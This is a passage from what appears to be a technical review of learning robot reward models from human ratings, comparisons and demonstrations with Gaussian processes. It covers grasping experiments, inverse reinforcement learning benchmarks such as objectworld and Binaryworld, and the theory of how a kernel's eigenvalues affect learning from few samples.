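Daniel and colleagues did the rating themselves. They knew how the system worked, and people without that knowledge might rate less consistently. Daniel and colleagues list tests with non-expert users as future work.

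Daniel and colleagues also made their claims a little more modest between the two versions. In 2014, they wrote that the reward model could be used for "(reasonably) different objects". The 2015 version reports the same experiment but says "other similar objects", which fits the evidence better.

The most useful missing comparison is with the hand-coded formula. The robot had already learned to lift the box using that formula, so it might have learned a robust grasp of the pestle with it as well. In that case, the trial would mainly show that total force is a good measure of how well the robot holds small solid objects, and the human ratings would explain little of the success.

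The experimenters also did not repeat the pestle trial with another kernel or other features. In the 2015 version, Daniel and colleagues say that the method can learn complicated tasks from simple features because it uses automatic relevance determination. They report no experiment with this turned off, and the explanation is least convincing for the trial that supplied the pestle's reward model, because that trial had only six ratings.

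The same version leaves the effect of different kernels to future work, but part of that comparison could have been made without further use of the robot. The experimenters had labelled the pestle grasps to plot their results, so they could have refitted the reward model to the six ratings with several kernels and counted how often each one ranked a firm pestle grasp above a failed one. This would have measured accuracy, but measuring policy performance would have needed a new trial for each kernel.

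The closest thing to a comparison of features comes from a different task, swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor. In simulation, Daniel and colleagues used one feature, the distance of the tip from the top, and some of the learned swings overshot before settling. On a real robot they added the pendulum's total energy, because it helps to separate attempts that build up momentum from attempts to swing straight up. They didn't know in advance what energy to aim for, but could learn it from ratings. The robot learned the swing in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. This is an attractive use of ratings, but they didn't test the robot without the energy feature or reuse the reward on a different pendulum.

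### Preferences, three grasp types and 20 objects

The box and the pestle needed only one style of grasp. Pinsler's 2017 master's thesis from the same university, *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences*, extended the approach to three styles, from a fingertip pinch to grips that enclose the object. The robot was a simulated KUKA arm with a five-fingered hand. A preprint by Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, submitted to a 2018 robotics conference, describes the same method more briefly.

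The method learns from comparisons between grasps rather than from ratings. Its reward model uses three features: how far the object moved sideways, how far it moved vertically, and how much it rotated. When people care about orientation, these features should transfer to new objects better than fingertip forces, because a tilted pestle and a tilted box are both measured as rotation, whatever forces the fingers applied.

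The robot can only compute these features after a grasp, so for each style Pinsler added another reward model that predicts the result beforehand. Its inputs are 12 numbers that describe where the thumb and index finger would touch the object and 10 that describe the planned motion. It trains on scores from the model of human preferences. The robot uses its predictions to choose a style and a place to grasp.

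A toy task shows why it helps to model preferences using a few features of the result. A simulated robot arm had to throw a ball at a target from the left or the right side of a hilly landscape. With a reward model based on the distance from the target and the speed of the throw, the robot chose the better side 97% of the time after 500 throws. When it learned preferences directly from the target's position and the arm's movements, it chose correctly only 75% of the time.

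In the same task, when the robot requested only about ten comparisons, it quickly learned to choose the correct side, but its final throws were less accurate than with more comparisons. Pinsler suggests that the reward model had learned to score throws by the energy they needed but fitted the distance from the target poorly. Energy was enough to choose a side, since the nearer side needs a gentler throw, but not enough to learn precise throws. Checking only the choice of side would therefore not have revealed the problem with the reward model.

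For the grasping test, Pinsler gave the robot 12 demonstrations of each style, using two objects per style. The success rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 58% to 89% over 250 further grasps of these six objects. Because the robot already had demonstrations of all six, this result shows that it learned to grasp known objects better, but does not measure how well it grasps new ones.

The thesis also reports a harder test, which the preprint leaves out. Pinsler used 20 objects that resembled the demonstrated ones in shape. The robot successfully grasped half of them at the start, about 25% after 50 practice grasps, and 53% after 500, which is roughly where it began. He concludes that the method could not fully generalise to these familiar objects in that time. This result is in one respect more informative than the pestle trial, because it covers many objects and the robot could have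 succeeded on some and failed on others.

It is much less clear what caused the drop, which could have come from the reward models, the policies or the choice of places to grasp. The robot had 25 grasps per object on average, compared with about 42 in the six-object test. Pinsler also changed how the program produced the cloud of surface points that it uses to find places to grasp. The earlier procedure sampled points along the edges of each 3D model, which happened to leave out some flat regions that are bad places to grasp. It could not handle books or boxes, so he sampled the whole surface instead, which made good places harder to find.

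Pinsler could have separated these causes in simulation, because a program generated all the "human" comparisons from a known formula plus random error. He could have checked how often the preference model ranked grasps of the 20 objects correctly, but he reports only the success rate of the whole system.

The formula also rewarded the number of contact points between the hand and the object, which the three features do not measure. If one grasp has twice as many contacts as another and the object moves identically in both, the formula gives the first a reward about 0.7 higher. With the random error that Pinsler added, the simulated person would prefer that grasp about 69% of the time. The reward model must give both grasps the same score, so it can only treat this preference as noise. This probably did little harm, but it shows how easily an experimenter can leave out a feature, even when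 writing both the reward and the features.

Pinsler used the squared exponential kernel throughout and suspects that it is too smooth for grasping, where the reward jumps when a grasp just manages to lift the object. He suggests summing two kernels with different length scales, one for whether the object left the table and one for differences among successful or failed grasps. If both are squared exponential kernels, the sum is still smooth, but the short length scale allows a steep rise while the long one still captures slower trends. He did not test the idea and left the comparison of kernels for later, as the original study had done three years earlier.

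### Rewards for handing over a bottle

A robot that hands an object to a person faces a similar problem, because only the person can judge whether the handover felt right. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) taught a robot to hand a water bottle to people who were moving. The robot learned the reward from noisy human feedback and adapted its handover to the person's motion. The new situations in this case were new movements by the receiver. Kupcsik and colleagues name adapting to an object's shape, weight and surface texture as a future challenge.

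The handover system's choice of inputs would make generalising to new objects harder. According to Pinsler and colleagues, the system learns human preferences as a function of the same parameters that control the robot's movement. This lets the robot predict the reward of a movement before making it. But a grip setting and release time that people like for a half-full bottle might let a full one slip. The old feedback would then be misleading, because the right reward has changed while the inputs have not. If the inputs described the result instead, such as how hard the receiver had to pull, the old feedback could still apply and only the settings would need to change. Pinsler and colleagues also argue that a reward defined on the control parameters needs far more feedback than one defined on results, because it has more inputs and Gaussian processes with the usual kernels extrapolate poorly.

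Later handover research has used much more human data. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people and added preference learning. In their user studies, a robot that adjusted to the receiver's movements was faster and more comfortable than one that assumed the receiver would stand still. This comparison tested how the robot handled the receiver's motion, so it doesn't show whether the learning generalises to new objects.

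### Kernels that compare the objects

The fingertip-force model transfers to new objects because its input contains no information about the object. Another approach is to add object features to the input and use a kernel to set how far a result for one object applies to another. The model could then treat an egg carton differently from a metal-filled box even when the forces match. Most experiments with this approach use a reward that a robot can measure or a program can calculate, rather than a person's judgement of the grasps.

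*Dex-Net 1.0* (Mahler, Pokorny and colleagues, 2016) did this on a large scale, with more than 10,000 3D object models and 2.5 million grasps with a two-jawed gripper. The reward of a grasp was its estimated probability of force closure, meaning that the fingers could resist outside forces on the object from any direction. The estimate allowed for errors in the position of the object and gripper and in the friction between them.

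Estimating that probability takes many samples, and a new object has many possible grasps. The planner therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, dividing a limited number of tries among options with uncertain payoffs. It also assumes that the rewards are correlated, so samples from a stored object can raise or lower the estimate for a similar grasp on the new one. To find similar objects, *Dex-Net 1.0* uses neural networks that process several views of a 3D model. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), the next system in the series, cites the earlier one as evidence that stored objects and grasps reduce the number of samples needed for robust grasp planning.

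For a new jam jar, such a planner could start with grasps that worked on similar jars. But it would not learn that one side has wet paint, because force closure is the same on both sides. A large collection of objects speeds up the search for firm grasps but adds no information about anything else people want.

Objects that differ overall can share a part that matters for grasping. A robot can hold both a saucepan and a hammer by the handle, for example. Kroemer, Ugur and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel-based Approach to Direct Action Perception*, defined a kernel between parts of objects, so that experience with one handle could apply to another. A real robot using this kernel quickly learned to extend grasping and pouring to new objects. *Generalizing Manipulations using Vision Kernels* is also based on the idea that the relevant part of an object is often small, and compares the geometry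 of surfaces. The robot labels its own examples by trying an action and checking whether the desired effect occurred.

A kernel can also compare the places where two objects touch. Kroemer and Peters collect the points of contact, summarise them as a Gaussian distribution and use a Bhattacharyya kernel, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

$$k(p,q)=\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx.$$

The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. In one dimension, if both sets of contacts have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the similarity is 0.88 when their centres are 1 cm apart and 0.14 when they are 4 cm apart. A classifier uses these similarities to predict whether objects are interacting, such as one block supporting another.

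This kernel works with objects of any shape, but its summary of the contacts discards information. Suppose one block rests on two narrow supports, each 2 cm from its centre, and another rests on a flat surface that extends about 3.5 cm to either side of its centre. Along that line, the contacts have the same mean and variance, so the kernel gives the two cases a similarity of 1. If one block is less stable than the other, a model that uses only this kernel cannot learn this difference, which is the same kind of problem that a missing fingertip feature causes.

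Kernels of this type can work with little data. Kroemer, Leischnig and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel-based Approach to Learning Contact Distributions for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, trained classifiers on 30 examples each. The classifiers were right 97.5% of the time for stacking, 85.9% for lifting and 71.9% for blind grasping, and the robot could build small towers of assorted blocks. Blind grasping, the task closest to the box experiment, was the hardest to predict. This is consistent with the robot's success in the box experiment with six ratings, because a classifier must be right about both good and bad grasps, while a policy only needs the reward model to lead it to one good grasp.

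As Kroemer, Leischnig and colleagues point out, a robot can often label its own examples by testing whether an interaction works, so adding another object takes only robot time. But a person has to tell the robot if they prefer a cup upright or don't want fingers on the lenses of their glasses. Oliver Kroemer and Jan Peters worked on both these kernels and the study of the box and pestle, so they had tried both human ratings and kernels between objects, although the pestle trial did not combine them.

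### Earlier objects as a prior

A kernel over objects needs a definition of similarity, which is hard to write down for photographs. In *Visual Prediction of Priors for Articulated Object Interaction*, Moses, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by putting earlier experience into the prior mean. A neural network takes a picture of a door or sliding mechanism and predicts the reward for each possible action, which is the distance the mechanism would move. A Gaussian process then starts from these predictions instead of from zero and corrects them as the robot tries actions.

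Suppose the network predicts that a leftward pull will move a new door 30 cm, a slightly different leftward pull 28 cm, and a rightward pull 10 cm. The robot tries the first pull and the door doesn't move, so the prediction was 30 cm too high. If the kernel gives the two leftward pulls a correlation of 0.88, the prediction for the second falls by about 26 cm, to roughly 2 cm. The prediction for the rightward pull stays at 10 cm if the kernel gives it no correlation with the first, so the robot will probably try that next. The kernel here compares only actions on the same door, so any comparison between doors comes from the network.

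Moses and colleagues tested this in simulation on 50 new mechanisms at a time, with five separately trained networks. A trial ended when the robot came within 5% of the greatest possible movement, or after 100 attempts. The median number of attempts fell as the network trained on more mechanisms, and a well-trained robot sometimes succeeded on its first attempt. Results also varied less between mechanisms. A Gaussian process did not improve, because it started from zero each time.

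The network's predictions improved faster for some new sliders than for others, and Moses and colleagues think this probably depends on how closely each slider resembled the training examples. Early in training, poor predictions could make the robot spend its first attempts on actions that did nothing, so starting from scratch could be faster. The robot eventually recovered, because every failed attempt corrected the predictions. With a poorly trained network, ten exploratory attempts gave much better results than taking the action the network scored highest.

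The pestle trial had no such correction because nobody rated the new grasps. A robot can measure its reward each time it pulls a door, but it has to ask a person whether they like a grasp.

The choice of training data also mattered. Most random actions on doors produced no movement, so a network trained on them learned less than one trained on actions the robot had chosen in order to find movement. For sliders, which are easier to move, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. Similarly, if a person rates only failed grasps of earlier objects, a model may learn very little about what a good grasp of the next object looks like.

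Moses and colleagues also ran the slider model on a real Baxter robot as a proof of concept. The robot successfully explored a real slider that was new to it, although the network received a simulated picture of the mechanism instead of a photograph. The arm's slight flexibility helped, because imperfect actions still moved the slider a little and gave the robot some reward to learn from.

A network trained on human ratings of earlier objects could supply a prior mean in the same way, and a few ratings of the new object could then correct it. The obstacle is the amount of data, since 100 attempts on each of 100 training doors give the network 10,000 rewards to learn from, while the person in the first box trial gave six. The experiment by Fleytoux and colleagues used one to four human labels per object, which is closer to what people could realistically provide, but it relies on image features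 learned without labels.

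## Simulations in which the true reward is known

It is not clear why Pinsler's simulated hand performed poorly with 20 new objects. Simpler simulations make such failures easier to explain. In these, the experimenter writes the true reward as a formula, which is hidden from the learner, and a program uses it to generate demonstrations or comparisons. If the simulated world is small enough, a computer can also find the best policy for any reward, so a bad result on a new map points to the reward model rather than to poor training of the policy.

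Experimenters can also generate as many random simulated worlds as they like, which gives much more evidence than testing a single object such as a pestle. They can describe the same world with different features, or fit different kernels to the same features, to see how much each choice matters. The studies below varied the features much more than the kernels.

### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

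The 2011 method of Levine and colleagues uses a Gaussian process as its reward model, but it has only demonstrations to learn from. It therefore needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The method assumes that a demonstrator in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a'),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. If one of five possible moves is worth 2 more than each of the others, the demonstrator picks it 65% of the time. A gap of 5 raises this to 97%. The formula allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rare.

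The program starts with guesses for the kernel's parameters and for the rewards $\mathbf{u}$ at a limited set of feature values, including those of every state on the demonstrated paths. The Gaussian process extends these guesses to all the other states. The program then computes $Q$, $V$ and the log probability of the demonstrated actions. It adds the log marginal likelihood of the guessed rewards, which favours simple kernels, and adjusts all the guesses together to raise the total.

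In a new world, the program predicts rewards with the same kind of weighted sum as for the paper cups, using the inferred rewards $\mathbf{u}$ in place of ratings. Fitting a separate reward to every location on the map could explain the demonstrations just as well, but those rewards would be useless on any other map.

### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues tested the method in objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered at random. The agent can step in four directions or stay still, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a random direction instead. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2. It is negative in cells near outer colour 1 but not outer colour 2, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

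A cell can be described with either continuous or discrete features. The continuous features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, so there are four when there are two colours. The discrete features replace each distance with 32 yes-or-no values, one for each possible threshold, giving 128 in the two-colour case.

The learner received between four and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. Levine and colleagues then tested the learned reward on the original map and on four new maps with the objects in different places, and they repeated each test with eight different random environments. The score is the expected value difference,

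$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi^*\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t)\,\Big|\,\hat\pi\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned one, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The true reward $r$ scores both policies. If the best policy earns 20 and the learned reward leads to a policy that earns 15, the difference is 5, and a perfect result is zero. This score measures policy performance, so it ignores any error in the learned reward that leaves the best route unchanged.

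With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, they continued to do so as the number of colours rose from two to 12. With 12 colours there are 24 distances, only two of which affect the reward.

This is good evidence that the method can ignore irrelevant features, although the paper does not repeat the test with all the relevance weights held equal. The distractors were also easy to identify in one respect, because the demonstrations contained evidence that they did not matter. Their distances varied across about a thousand cells, whereas the weight of the paper cups did not vary.

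Sixteen demonstrations can also convey far more information than six ratings of a box. They include 128 actions, and each choice among five moves conveys at most 2.3 bits, so the total could be as high as about 300 bits. The objectworld learner also had an exact description of how each action moves the agent, and its simulated demonstrators chose actions by exactly the formula the method assumes.

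The new maps were fairly similar to the old ones. The same random process placed the objects, so the distances covered much the same range as before, and the test didn't show what happens when a feature takes values far outside that range. The rules of movement also stayed the same, so the test couldn't reveal whether the learned reward depended on them.

### Why linear rewards failed on the same features

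Levine and colleagues gave the same features to several methods that learn a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of the features. These methods improved with more demonstrations but always did worse than the Gaussian process. The reason is easiest to see with two yes-or-no features and rewards of +1 and −1. The last column shows the linear reward with the least squared error when all four combinations of the features are equally common.

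| Near colour 1 | Near colour 2 | True reward | Best linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | +0.5 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | +1 | +0.5 |

Being near colour 2 adds 2 to the true reward if colour 1 is also near, and otherwise adds nothing. A linear reward has to add the same amount in both situations, and the best compromise is 1. An agent with this reward would head for objects of colour 2 whether or not colour 1 was nearby. More demonstrations can't fix this, because no choice of weights gives the right reward in all four cases.

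The linear methods did worse with the continuous features. A weighted sum of distances can only express that closer is always better or always worse, so it cannot represent a threshold between three cells away and four. The Gaussian process stayed about as accurate as before. Its kernel multiplies the similarities of the separate features, so it treats two cells as similar only if they match on every feature that matters. What the model learns about cells near both colours therefore has little effect on its predictions for cells near only one.

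An earlier method by the same three researchers, which builds logical combinations of features, also did worse than the Gaussian process, although it is also nonlinear. The researchers think this was probably because it assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and these demonstrators made mistakes.

### Good results on the old road, bad results on a new one

In a second test, a simulated car drove on a three-lane highway at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The demonstrated policy was to drive as fast as possible, but at no more than double the traffic's speed when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features gave the car's speed and lane and its distance from the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle, ahead and behind.

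With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the other methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. According to Levine and colleagues, the other methods had learned rewards that worked on the training road but depended on the wrong features.

A linear reward could fail in this way because it can't penalise speed only near the police. It can reward speed and separately penalise being near a police car. This may produce the right behaviour on a road where the police are easy to avoid. But if the car has to pass them, the linear reward is highest when it passes at top speed, because this shortens the time spent near them, even though the true reward penalises speed there.

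People also demonstrated the policy, giving between two and 16 examples. The Gaussian process performed about as well with these as with the simulated demonstrations, so its success did not depend on demonstrators following the assumed formula exactly. A second policy, which avoided high speeds in the rightmost lane, gave similar results.

Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods. They expect a linear method to do about as well as theirs when the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features.

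### Fewer examples or simpler features

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tested two sets of features on the same task, moving a simulated two-jointed arm. The true reward had a peak in the middle of the plane with four pits around it, and penalised large joint torques. One feature set covered the plane with a grid of 25 evenly spaced bumps, and the other consisted only of the two coordinates of the arm's tip.

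Their method judges a candidate reward by its shape around each demonstrated path. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the slope of the path's total reward as the actions change, $H$ is the curvature and $d$ is the number of action values, the approximate log likelihood is

$$\tfrac12\mathbf{g}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{g}+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

This is high when the total reward peaks sharply at the demonstrated path, so that any small change to the actions would lower the reward. The demonstrator need not have found the best path overall. The reward is linear in the features in one version of the method and a Gaussian process in the other.

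With only the two coordinates, the Gaussian process learned the reward and the linear version could not. A linear function of two coordinates is a tilted plane, so its highest point is always at an edge. With the grid, the linear version is a weighted sum of bumps, which can form both the peak and the pits. On a related task, finding a path across a plane with the same kind of reward, the linear version needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian process. Levine and Koltun conclude that a linear reward needs fewer examples when suitable features are available, while a Gaussian process can work with much less expressive ones.

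The tests of each learned reward used 32 new starting positions but the same landscape. If the peak moved, the arm would still reach for the old spot, because both feature sets describe fixed places on the plane. Objectworld's features are distances to objects, so when an object moves, the predicted reward moves with it. Features can therefore be expressive enough for a Gaussian process or a linear model to fit one environment without being useful in the next.

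Levine and Koltun also used the Gaussian process to learn three human driving styles, each from sixteen 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, against the person's 158.2. The learned tailgater was less accurate. It averaged 97.5 km/h against the person's 115.3, and spent 111 seconds close behind other cars against the person's 99.5. Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the comparison can only show whether the behaviour looks similar.

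### Learning from up to 200 comparisons

Comparisons give less information than demonstrations, so the choice between a linear reward and a Gaussian process matters more. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two in three simulations. In Driver, four features describe how a car moves around another car. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and the features are how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. Swimmer is a three-link robot that moves across a plane, and its ten features are averages of its raw positions, speeds and torques. An earlier version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), tested only Driver and Tosser.

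A simulated person with a known true reward answered up to 200 comparison questions, with some random error. The true reward was either linear or a polynomial of degree two with random coefficients, and each experiment ran five times. Both learners chose their own questions to gain as much information as possible.

When the true reward was a polynomial, the Gaussian process predicted the person's answers better in all three simulations. The linear model's accuracy varied a lot between runs because some random polynomials are nearly linear. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in Driver and Tosser, but in Swimmer it was still behind after 200 questions, though improving.

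Bıyık and colleagues attribute the Swimmer result to the number of features, and the kernel formula supports this. If two attempts differ by one length scale in every feature, their covariance is 37% of the maximum with two features, 14% with four and 0.7% with ten. With ten features, each answer therefore affects the predictions for a much smaller share of possible attempts. A linear model has only ten weights to learn, and every answer helps to determine them.

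Their kernel uses a single length scale for all the features. Giving each feature its own, as automatic relevance determination does, would probably not have helped much here, because the linear true reward gave each of the ten features its own random weight and few of them were safe to ignore. Adding a linear term would suit this problem better. Levine and Koltun's 2012 model already allowed for one, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a future system could learn whether the true reward is linear.

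These experiments measured generalisation only within the training distribution. A program generated both the training and test attempts by choosing actions at random, and the car, capsule and swimmer never changed. Most random attempts are uninteresting, since the Tosser robot often misses the capsule altogether. Bıyık and colleagues therefore selected test attempts that were at least a minimum distance apart in feature space. They warn that with too many test attempts, the uninteresting ones dominate again, and reward models learned from random questions can seem to generalise as well as those learned from carefully chosen ones.

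A further experiment, with 50 runs per simulation, tested both how well each method predicted preferences and how well it found the best attempt. In one version of the Gaussian process, every question included the attempt that the model currently predicted to be best. This version was poor at predicting preferences in general, but in Swimmer the attempts it selected as best were closer to the true optimum than those of any other method, throughout the 200 questions. Choosing questions this way is sensible if the robot will only ever do one task. It is riskier if the reward model has to work for another object, because the attempt predicted to be best may become impossible, as happened to the box grasp when the thumb failed, and the model would have learned little about the alternatives from the person's answers.

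Ten people also taught a real robot the mini-golf game, with the speed and angle of the shot as the only features. Each model learned from 15 comparisons per person. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of the answers to further questions, and the linear model 62%. On a nine-point scale, people rated the Gaussian process's chosen shot 6.9 on average and the linear model's 3.4. A linear reward is always highest at a corner of the permitted speeds and angles, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle.

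A second Gaussian process, which learned from randomly chosen questions, also predicted only 62% correctly, though its shots earned a better rating of 5.1. With so few comparisons, a flexible model needed well-chosen questions to predict better than the linear one. Each person answered only five test questions, or 50 in all. The targets also never moved, and because the features describe only the shot, moving the targets would make the learned reward useless.

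### When similar features have opposite rewards

The squared exponential kernel suits objectworld because neighbouring distances usually earn the same reward. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) presents Binaryworld, where similar features often earn different rewards. Every cell of its grid is red or blue, and a cell's nine features are the colours of the three-by-three block centred on it. The true reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

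One block has four blue cells and a reward of +1. Of the nine patterns that differ from it in one cell, five have a reward of −1 and four have zero, so none of its closest neighbours has the same reward.

The problem persists even with almost complete data. Suppose a person rated 511 of the 512 possible patterns without error, leaving out one with four blue cells. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a prior mean of zero predicts a negative reward for the missing pattern, whatever its length scales. With a length scale of 0.5, where changing one cell's colour counts as a distance of 1, the prediction is −1.17. Automatic relevance determination does not help, because all nine cells matter. The S-shaped warp that Levine and colleagues used does not help either, because a feature with two values still has two values after warping.

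Using the number of blue cells as the only feature would solve this, because it has just ten possible values, so ten ratings are enough to cover all 512 patterns. Changing the kernel can have the same effect. Duvenaud's method for ignoring the order of two fingers extends to nine cells, and a model using the resulting kernel predicts the same reward for every pattern with four blue cells. Both solutions require someone to realise that the reward depends only on the number of blue cells.

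Wulfmeier and colleagues instead trained a neural network with two hidden layers, which can learn to count. With 128 demonstrations, it reconstructed the reward accurately. The 2011 method got some of the patterns in the demonstrations right but gave wrong rewards for patterns that were not in them, as the calculation above would suggest. It needed more demonstrations to do well because it had to learn the patterns more or less one at a time.

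On objectworld, the Gaussian process learned a good model after only a few demonstrations, while the network needed more to reach the same performance. The network was very slightly more prone to overfitting as distractor colours were added. Another network, given the raw positions of the objects instead of distances, needed still more demonstrations but eventually approached the same performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that robots can collect plenty of data, but this does not help when a person has to supply every rating.

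### How much do these results reveal about kernels?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to comparing kernels. In its model, one layer of Gaussian processes turns the original features $x$ into new coordinates $d(x)$, and another predicts the reward from those coordinates. The covariance of two states is therefore $k(d(x),d(x'))$, where the learner fits $d$ to the demonstrations. The warped kernel of 2011 also transforms the features, but it transforms each one separately. A deep Gaussian process can combine features, so it can place all the patterns with four blue cells close together.

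On Binaryworld, both the deep model and the 2011 method performed satisfactorily on the training map, but the deep model did much better on new maps. In plots of its learned coordinates, states with the same reward cluster together, whereas in the original features the same states are mixed together. This supports the idea that the measure of similarity was what failed to transfer.

The deep model also did better on objectworld, for both old and new maps, which is a little surprising because the 2011 paper had already reported results as good as the true reward. However, Jin and colleagues changed the distances in the reward rule so that the positive region included only states within one step of a red object, which makes the region smaller and probably harder to learn. They also fitted the deep model by a different method, which accounts for some of the uncertainty in the learned coordinates,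 so the improvement may not come only from the kernel. They do not compare the model with Wulfmeier and colleagues' network.

The 2011 experiments can't isolate the effect of the kernel either. Levine and colleagues used the warped kernel for continuous features and an ordinary squared exponential kernel for discrete ones, and the paper does not compare the two on the same features. The supplementary page lists no comparison of kernels. Levine and Koltun used only one type of kernel, as did Bıyık and colleagues.

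The continuous version of objectworld would be a good place to compare kernels, since warping has no real effect on binary features. Levine and colleagues called for further study of kernels in 2011 and published their code. An experimenter could fit reward models with squared exponential, Matérn and warped kernels to the same demonstrations, then score all three on new maps. The length scales would need to be fitted separately for each kernel.

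## What learning theory predicts for few samples and changed objects

Without an experiment that compares kernels on the same features, the best guide to how much the kernel matters is the theory of kernel regression. It applies here because the mean prediction of a Gaussian process also solves another problem, called kernel ridge regression:

$$\hat R=\arg\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(o_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

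The first term measures how badly a function $f$ fits the $n$ ratings. The second penalises functions that the kernel makes implausible, such as one that changes rapidly when the length scale is long. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) gives the solution as $\mathbf{y}^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(o)$. With $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance, this is the formula used to predict the rewards for the paper cups. Results about the accuracy of kernel ridge regression therefore apply to the predicted reward, but not to the variance that a Gaussian process also gives.

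### Which parts of a reward a kernel learns first

A kernel divides every possible reward function into patterns called eigenmodes. If training inputs follow the distribution $p$, an eigenmode $\phi_j$ and its eigenvalue $\eta_j$ satisfy

$$\int p(o')\,k(o,o')\,\phi_j(o')\,do'=\eta_j\,\phi_j(o).$$

Using a kernel means assuming that the reward contains a lot of the patterns with large eigenvalues. For a squared exponential kernel, broad patterns such as a steady rise with force have large eigenvalues, and fine ripples have small ones. The true reward is a sum of modes, $R=\sum_j a_j\phi_j$, and $a_j^2$ is the amount of the reward in mode $j$.

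Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derive the average squared error after $n$ ratings with noise variance $\sigma^2$:

$$E=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_j\frac{\kappa^2a_j^2+\sigma^2n\eta_j^2}{(\kappa+n\eta_j)^2},$$

$$\kappa=\lambda+\sum_j\frac{\kappa\eta_j}{\kappa+n\eta_j},\qquad \gamma=\sum_j\frac{n\eta_j^2}{(\kappa+n\eta_j)^2}.$$

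The model has learned a mode well once $n\eta_j$ is much larger than $\kappa$, so it learns the modes with large eigenvalues first. A few ratings are enough only if most of the true reward lies in those modes. Canatar and colleagues call this match between the kernel and the reward "task-model alignment" and measure it by the share of the reward in the first few modes.

An example with two modes shows the effect. Suppose each grasp is either firm or loose ($x_1=\pm1$) and leaves the object either level or tilted ($x_2=\pm1$), with all four combinations equally common. The kernel $k(o,o')=x_1x_1'+0.01\,x_2x_2'$ gives firmness an eigenvalue of 1 and levelness an eigenvalue of 0.01. Let the reward have a variance of 1 and the ratings a noise variance of 0.1. One person cares mostly about firmness and another mostly about levelness. The table shows the squared error the formula predicts for each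 person, where 1 is no better than ignoring the ratings.

| True reward | 6 ratings | 28 ratings | 60 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% firmness, 10% levelness | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 10% firmness, 90% levelness | 0.527 | 0.078 | 0.023 |

The second person has to give 28 ratings to reach the accuracy that the first reaches with six. Both use the same features, which contain everything either person cares about, so the whole difference comes from the 0.01 in the kernel.

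The formula is an approximation that Canatar and colleagues derive with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Formally, it holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity, but they find that it still describes average results well for very small samples. It also does so here, where averaging over every possible set of six grasps gives exact errors of 0.074 and 0.516. An unlucky set of six rated grasps can give a much larger error than these averages.

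With only two modes, a designer could avoid the choice by giving both an eigenvalue of 1, which lowers the error to about 0.05 for both people. This doesn't work with many modes. If a kernel weights 100 modes equally, 94% of the error remains after six noiseless ratings. To learn from few ratings, a kernel has to give some patterns more weight than others, and it will be slow to learn a reward made of the patterns with less weight.

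### Evidence for the learning curves

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. With the same kernel, separating 0s from 1s took fewer examples than separating 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues for the two tasks were very similar, but the first few modes accounted for more of the target function for 0s and 1s.

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) shows how the best kernel depends on the task. Its features are the responses of simulated neurons. With 12 examples, neurons whose responses varied smoothly fitted a slowly changing target almost perfectly, while neurons with rapidly varying responses did not. The result was reversed for a rapidly changing target. With 120 examples, both sets of neurons fitted both targets. A comparison of kernels using hundreds of ratings could therefore find no difference,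 even if the choice of kernel matters a great deal with ten ratings.

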